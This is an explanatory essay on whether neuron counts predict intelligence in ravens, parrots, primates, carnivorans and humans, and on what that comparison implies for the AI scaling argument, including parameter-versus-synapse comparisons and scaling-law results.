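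The cerebellum may still contribute to parrot cognition, even though it holds a smaller share of the neurons. Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues found that a relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum is greatly enlarged in parrots. Primates also have an expanded pathway between the cortex and the cerebellum, but it takes a different route through the brain.

Pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as a mammal's, according to Güntürkün and colleagues. This helps to explain how a small bird can fuel so many of them.

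### The gap between ravens and chimpanzees

The table below lists neuron counts and scores on the cylinder task. The macaw figure is an estimate, assuming that the highest parrot total, 3.14 billion neurons, is split between the pallium and cerebellum in the usual parrot ratio. The macaque figure comes from the primate scaling rule.

| Animal | Brain size | Pallial or cortical neurons | Cylinder score |
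|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14.5 cm³ | 1.2 billion | 100% |
| Macaw | about 20 g | up to 1.9 billion (estimate) | 45% (average for parrots) |
| Capuchin monkey | 66.6 cm³ | 1.1 billion | 95.9% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 cm³ | 1.8 billion (estimate) | 80% |
| Chimpanzee | 368 cm³ | 7.4 billion | 100% |
| Gorilla | 490 cm³ | 8 to 9 billion (estimate) | 94.4% |

Ravens and macaws have neuron counts in the same range as the two monkeys, in brains a fraction of the size. A macaw may even have more than half as many pallial neurons as a minke whale has in its two-kilogram cortex. Neuron count predicts the birds' intelligence better than brain size does, because ranking by brain size would put both birds far below any monkey in the table.

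Neuron counts don't explain the comparison with apes as well. A chimpanzee has six times as many cortical neurons as a raven has pallial neurons. In songbirds, the mass of the pallium rises in proportion to its number of neurons, so a jackdaw, whose brain is about a third the size of a raven's, should have around 0.4 billion pallial neurons. Jackdaws still outscored gorillas, which have roughly twenty times as many cortical neurons.

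The cylinder task may be too easy to show what an ape's extra neurons can do, but then it is also poor evidence that birds match apes. If apes do better than corvids on harder tests, that would fit the idea that neuron number predicts intelligence, but if corvids do equally well, total neuron number can't be what limits them.

Ströckens and colleagues propose counting only associative neurons, which in birds are mostly in two parts of the pallium, the mesopallium and nidopallium. Together these have 238 to 330 million neurons per hemisphere in the three corvids, compared with 124 million in the ostrich, 46 million in the chicken and 31 million in the pigeon. The researchers estimate that a chimpanzee's prefrontal cortex, the region most closely tied to planning and decisions, has just under 300 million per hemisphere, which is within the corvid range.

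Comparing neuron numbers in the crow's mesopallium and nidopallium with those in the chimpanzee's prefrontal cortex favors the crow. The two crow regions contain about 80% of its pallial neurons, whereas the prefrontal cortex contains about 8% of a chimpanzee's cortical neurons. Chimpanzees have many associative neurons elsewhere in the cortex, as Güntürkün and colleagues acknowledge. If even a third of a chimpanzee's cortical neurons were associative, it would have about 1.2 billion of them per hemisphere, which would restore most of the gap in associative neurons between chimpanzees and crows.

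Comparisons among birds also provide little evidence that associative neurons predict intelligence better than pallial neurons as a whole. Associative neurons make up nearly the same share of the pallium in pigeons as in crows, so a count of all pallial neurons separates those two species just as well. The ostrich is a more useful case because its total is closer to a crow's, while its associative count is at most half the crow's. But nobody had tested ostriches' cognition. A collection of reports of innovative behaviour by birds included none about ostriches, and Ströckens and colleagues inferred from this that their cognition was limited.

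Güntürkün and colleagues accept that neuron number isn't enough to explain intelligence, and list four features that clever birds and apes evolved separately. Both have many associative neurons and an area that functions like the prefrontal cortex, which in birds is the nidopallium caudolaterale. Their associative areas receive a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and reward, and they have groups of neurons that can flexibly hold information in working memory. These features could plausibly contribute to intelligence, but finding them in both groups doesn't show that they cause it. Pigeons also have a nidopallium caudolaterale, yet they learn abstract rules more slowly than corvids and are worse at applying them to new material.

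Bird neurons may also differ from mammalian neurons in how much computation each one does. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, suggests that close packing helps neurons communicate and speeds up processing, which would let a raven do more with fewer neurons. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* (2020) argues instead that birds need more neurons for the same computation because they lack pyramidal neurons, the cells that form long connections across the mammalian cortex. If so, the gap with chimpanzees is even harder to explain.

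Wiring could compensate for small brain size, but the evidence so far doesn't show that clever species are wired differently from others. Even a pigeon's pallium has a network much like a mammal's, with specialised modules linked through central hubs. Güntürkün and colleagues therefore recommend mapping these connections in more and less capable species of the same class, such as a crow and a pigeon.

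## How well do neuron counts predict intelligence, and what follows for AI?

Among wild birds, species with more neurons in the pallium behave more flexibly, but few studies have tested the relationship in other animals. A good test needs neuron counts and behavioural scores for many species, plus a correction for shared ancestry. Ravens, rooks and jackdaws are alike partly because they inherited their brains and habits from the same ancestor, so they don't count as three independent pieces of evidence. Caspar and colleagues know of only one study, by Daniel Sol and colleagues in 2022, that combined measured counts with this correction.

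### Innovation in wild birds

Sol's team had neuron counts for 111 bird species, made with the isotropic fractionator. They measured intelligence using more than 4,400 published reports of wild birds eating a new food or getting food in a new way. They excluded owls, which are active at night when few people are watching, leaving 99 species. Because well-studied birds attract more reports regardless of intelligence, the team adjusted for the number of papers on each species. They also adjusted for each species' range and whether it lives in towns.

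Species with more neurons innovated more, both in absolute terms and for a given body mass. Neuron counts for the pallium, and to a lesser extent the cerebellum, predicted innovation better than counts for the brainstem, which is less directly involved in cognition. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, probably because density falls as bird brains get bigger. Dense packing therefore seems to help crows and parrots only by raising their total number of neurons.

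This partly supports Herculano-Houzel, who holds that the absolute number of neurons matters regardless of body size. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reviews earlier work that linked innovation in birds to relative brain size but not to absolute size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have big brains but poor cognitive skills. Sol and colleagues reconcile the two measures by arguing that birds that evolve many extra pallial neurons end up with brains that are large both in absolute terms and relative to their bodies. But if absolute and relative size increase together, it is hard to tell which matters more.

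Reports of feeding are a narrow but informative measure of intelligence. Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024), in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, found that among perching birds, technical innovation in the wild predicts problem-solving skill. However, *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* reports no correlation between innovation and brain size in 144 species introduced to new regions. This is weak evidence against a link between neuron number and intelligence, because the analysis used brain size rather than neuron number and did not account for ancestry.

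### The dispute over dinosaurs

The most direct debate about the value of neuron counts concerns *Tyrannosaurus rex*. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated from fossil skulls that large meat-eating dinosaurs had as many forebrain neurons as some primates, and proposed that their cognitive abilities were similar too. Caspar's group replied in *How smart was T. rex?* (2024) with much lower estimates, and called neuron counts "flawed proxies" for cognition in dinosaurs.

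In *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found Herculano-Houzel's view "somewhat reductive", but also rejected the claim that neuron counts, even if available, would reveal little about dinosaur cognition. For living birds and mammals, they called pallial neuron counts the "best available brain-based proxy" for cognitive performance.

Caspar and colleagues answered that the evidence for this ranking is thin. Jensen's team had cited 16 articles in support, but none used neuron counts, and most emphasised relative brain size. Caspar's team accepts that neuron counts correlate with cognitive performance, but argues that the correlation is too noisy to infer a species' behaviour from its count.

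The two positions are closer than they sound, since the best available proxy for intelligence can still be a poor one. Both teams agree that estimated neuron counts can't show how intelligent a dinosaur was. Caspar's team has the better case on whether neuron count is the best proxy, because too few studies have tested it to justify that ranking.

### Bigger bodies, more neurons

Larger animals also tend to have more neurons. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass explains 78% to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts across mammals, and about 90% among primates. In birds the figure is 60%, and 88% for parrots and songbirds alone. Humans and ravens both have about as many neurons as their body mass predicts.

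If large bodies need extra forebrain neurons for sensation and movement, a count of forebrain neurons partly measures body size. This makes the primate evidence harder to interpret, because apes outperform monkeys but have both larger bodies and more neurons. Almost anything that increases with body mass will therefore appear to predict primate intelligence. Body size could also be linked to intelligence even if the extra neurons don't serve the body. Big animals usually live longer, and Sol and colleagues point out that a long life gives an animal more time to benefit from what it learns.

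But body size can't explain everything. A gorilla weighs more than a person but has about half as many cortical neurons. Caspar's percentages come from logarithmic scales, on which a twofold difference like this looks small.

The link with body mass also breaks down among large carnivorans, the order that includes cats, dogs and bears. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, counted neurons in one or two animals from each of eight species:

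| Animal | Body mass | Cortical mass | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.5 kg | 24 g | 250 million |
| Raccoon | 6.2 kg | 24 g | 438 million |
| Dog (average of two) | 19.7 kg | 65 g | 528 million |
| Lion | 180 kg | 140 g | 545 million |
| Brown bear | 350 kg | 222 g | 251 million |

The claim in the paper's title depends on one golden retriever, because the average for the two dogs is slightly below the lion's count. The bear is more striking. It has no more cortical neurons than a cat, perhaps because a very large carnivoran can't get enough energy for both its body and a neuron-rich cortex. In a simple logarithmic fit to all eight species, uncorrected for ancestry, body mass explains only about 46% of the variation in cortical neurons. Giving a cat, a raccoon and a bear the same tasks would be a good way to separate the two explanations. If cortical neuron number is what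 matters, the raccoon should do best.

### Comparisons within a species

If extra neurons make an animal more intelligent, individuals with more of them should outperform others of their species. The best evidence comes from guppies that researchers bred for larger or smaller brains. Marhounová and colleagues reported in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (2019) that the fish's neuron numbers changed along with their brain size. Caspar's team accepts the guppy lines as evidence that extra neurons improve performance. Breeding may also have changed other features of the brain, but the guppy studies are still closer to an experiment than a comparison between a crow and an ape is.

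In laboratory mice, by contrast, a team that included Herculano-Houzel found no such effect. Caspar and colleagues cite evidence of a moderate effect in humans, but the evidence relies on anatomical proxies for neuron number and differs markedly between the sexes. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) notes that people with bigger brains have higher IQs on average, but that apparently nobody has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. Counting neurons requires dissolving the brain, so a person's intelligence would have to be tested before death.

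The variation in neuron number among humans is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis. Pakkenberg and Gundersen's highest count for a Danish brain was about twice their lowest, a difference about as large as that between an average person and a gorilla. Counting error must account for some of that spread. But if neuron number alone explained why people are more intelligent than gorillas, even half of that spread should produce enormous differences in intelligence between ordinary people.

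### What the extra neurons do

Andrew Barron and Faelan Mourmourakis argued in a 2024 review that researchers should pay more attention to how neurons connect. They pointed out that correlations between neuron number and cognitive ability weaken as studies include more varied groups of animals, whereas a general law of intelligence should hold more consistently across groups. On their account, the effect of adding neurons depends on where they go. Adding a layer to a network, opening a new pathway and changing the pattern of connections can each affect cognition differently.

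Insects can do a lot with small circuits. *Are bigger brains better?* describes network models that need very few neurons for simple forms of counting, attention and categorisation. Bigger brains often contain more copies of the same circuits, which can sharpen an animal's senses and let it store more memories without giving it a new kind of ability.

Caspar and colleagues share these doubts about raw counts, but they criticise Barron and Mourmourakis for using problematic methods to reconstruct many of their neuron numbers. Some of the noise may therefore come from bad estimates. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), Robert Barton and Louise Barrett raise an objection that better counts would not answer. They reject the idea that the cortex or pallium is an all-purpose computer, detached from sensation and movement, that varies between species mainly in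 capacity. If they are right, the same number of neurons can support quite different abilities in different animals, and no single ranking by intelligence will match the counts.

### From primate brains to larger networks

The AI scaling argument is that enlarging neural networks and their training yields greater intelligence, without a fundamentally new design. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts numbers called parameters, most of which set the strength of those connections. The essayist Gwern made a well-known case for the argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Gwern describes intelligence as "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at sufficient scale.

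Some people support this claim with evidence from brains. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is an enlarged primate brain, without a fundamentally new design.
2. Humans are more intelligent than other primates because they have more neurons.
3. Artificial networks gain intelligence from size in the same way.
4. Therefore, larger artificial networks will be more intelligent.

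In *How special are human brains among animal brains?*, Zhu raises the question behind the first two premises, which is whether human thought differs in kind from that of other animals or is a scaled-up version of it. Neuron counts favour the second view but can't establish it, because a brain could have the usual number of neurons for a primate of its size and still have unusual circuits that a cell count wouldn't detect. Defenders of the first premise reply that the human brain grew too quickly for evolution to redesign it. That makes a complete redesign unlikely, but a small change in wiring could still have had large effects, such as making language possible.

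Language is also a problem for the second premise. Humans have a little over twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, but they also have longer childhoods and can learn from what millions of others have discovered. The extra neurons may have been necessary for language, but they may not account for everything people achieved once they had it.

Pilot whales would be the clearest counterexample to the second premise if they had twice as many cortical neurons as people. The minke recount suggests that this figure may be a counting error. Correcting it would remove the counterexample, but it would not provide new evidence that neurons made humans intelligent.

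Elephants have more neurons than humans only because of the cerebellum, so the second premise can be true only of neurons in the right part of the brain. Similarly, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared language models of different sizes in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they found a much cleaner trend between size and performance once they left out the parameters in the table that converts words into numbers. They could check that choice against many models, whereas Herculano-Houzel had neuron counts from only one elephant.

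Birds bear on the third premise because they test whether size has similar effects in differently built systems. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* cites them as evidence that high intelligence can arise in brains very unlike ours, and that the number of cortical neurons may be among its most important biological foundations. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* compared birds with primates for the same reason, and the people who judged the animals' behaviour rated neither group as more intelligent.

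If two different brain layouts both produce intelligence, then intelligence doesn't depend on copying the primate cortex, which supports the scaling argument. But birds also show how much design affects what a given mass of brain can do. If a raven really matches a chimpanzee despite having a sixth as many neurons, design also affects what a given number of neurons can do.

### Parameters, neurons and training data

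Most parameters in an artificial neural network set the strength of a connection, so a parameter is more like a synapse, the junction between two neurons, than like a neuron. This distinction changes comparisons with brains by a factor of about a thousand. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters counts as a neuron, GPT-3 had eleven times as many neurons as the human cortex. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) instead converts each neuron into about 1,000 parameters, which gives the human cortex the equivalent of about 16 trillion parameters and makes GPT-3 about 1% of its size.

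The same essay estimates that the brain's main language areas have 400 to 700 million neurons, equivalent to 400 to 700 billion parameters. Google's 2022 language model PaLM was in that range, with 540 billion. Concluding from this that PaLM had reached human-level language ability would require assuming that a parameter does as much as a synapse, which nobody has shown.

Neuron and parameter counts also grow at different rates. In a simple network where every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, doubling the units in each layer quadruples the connections between layers. A curve relating intelligence to neuron count therefore can't be applied to parameter count.

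Training data has no exact counterpart in animals either. An animal learns from its own experience but starts with wiring that evolution has shaped over millions of generations, whereas a language model starts with random parameters and learns from a vast amount of human writing. In AI, the balance between model size and data matters a great deal. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on far more text than its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla performed better with the same amount of computation.

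The brain argument would have another weakness even if everyone agreed on the units. Species with more neurons also differ in their wiring, senses, lifespan and way of life, and natural selection has adjusted all of these together. We can't tell from a correlation between species what would happen if someone enlarged one brain and changed nothing else. The guppy experiments come closer to testing this, but only AI researchers can build the same design at many sizes and compare the results.

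### Direct evidence from AI

Such comparisons are much better evidence for the scaling argument than primate brains are. Kaplan and colleagues measured language models' loss, which is their error in predicting the next piece of text. They found that when data was plentiful, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. By that formula, a model with ten times as many parameters has about 16% less loss.

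Lower loss isn't the same as greater intelligence, just as a perfect score on the cylinder task isn't. But language models' capabilities did improve with size. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and had much the same design. *The Scaling Hypothesis* emphasises that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had built in that ability. GPT-3's loss also stayed close to the trend for smaller models. Gwern took this as a reason to expect further gains from larger models, and language models have since become far more capable.

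But researchers also learned to train models better, so size was not the only reason. A forecast based on parameter count alone would have wrongly ranked Gopher above Chinchilla.
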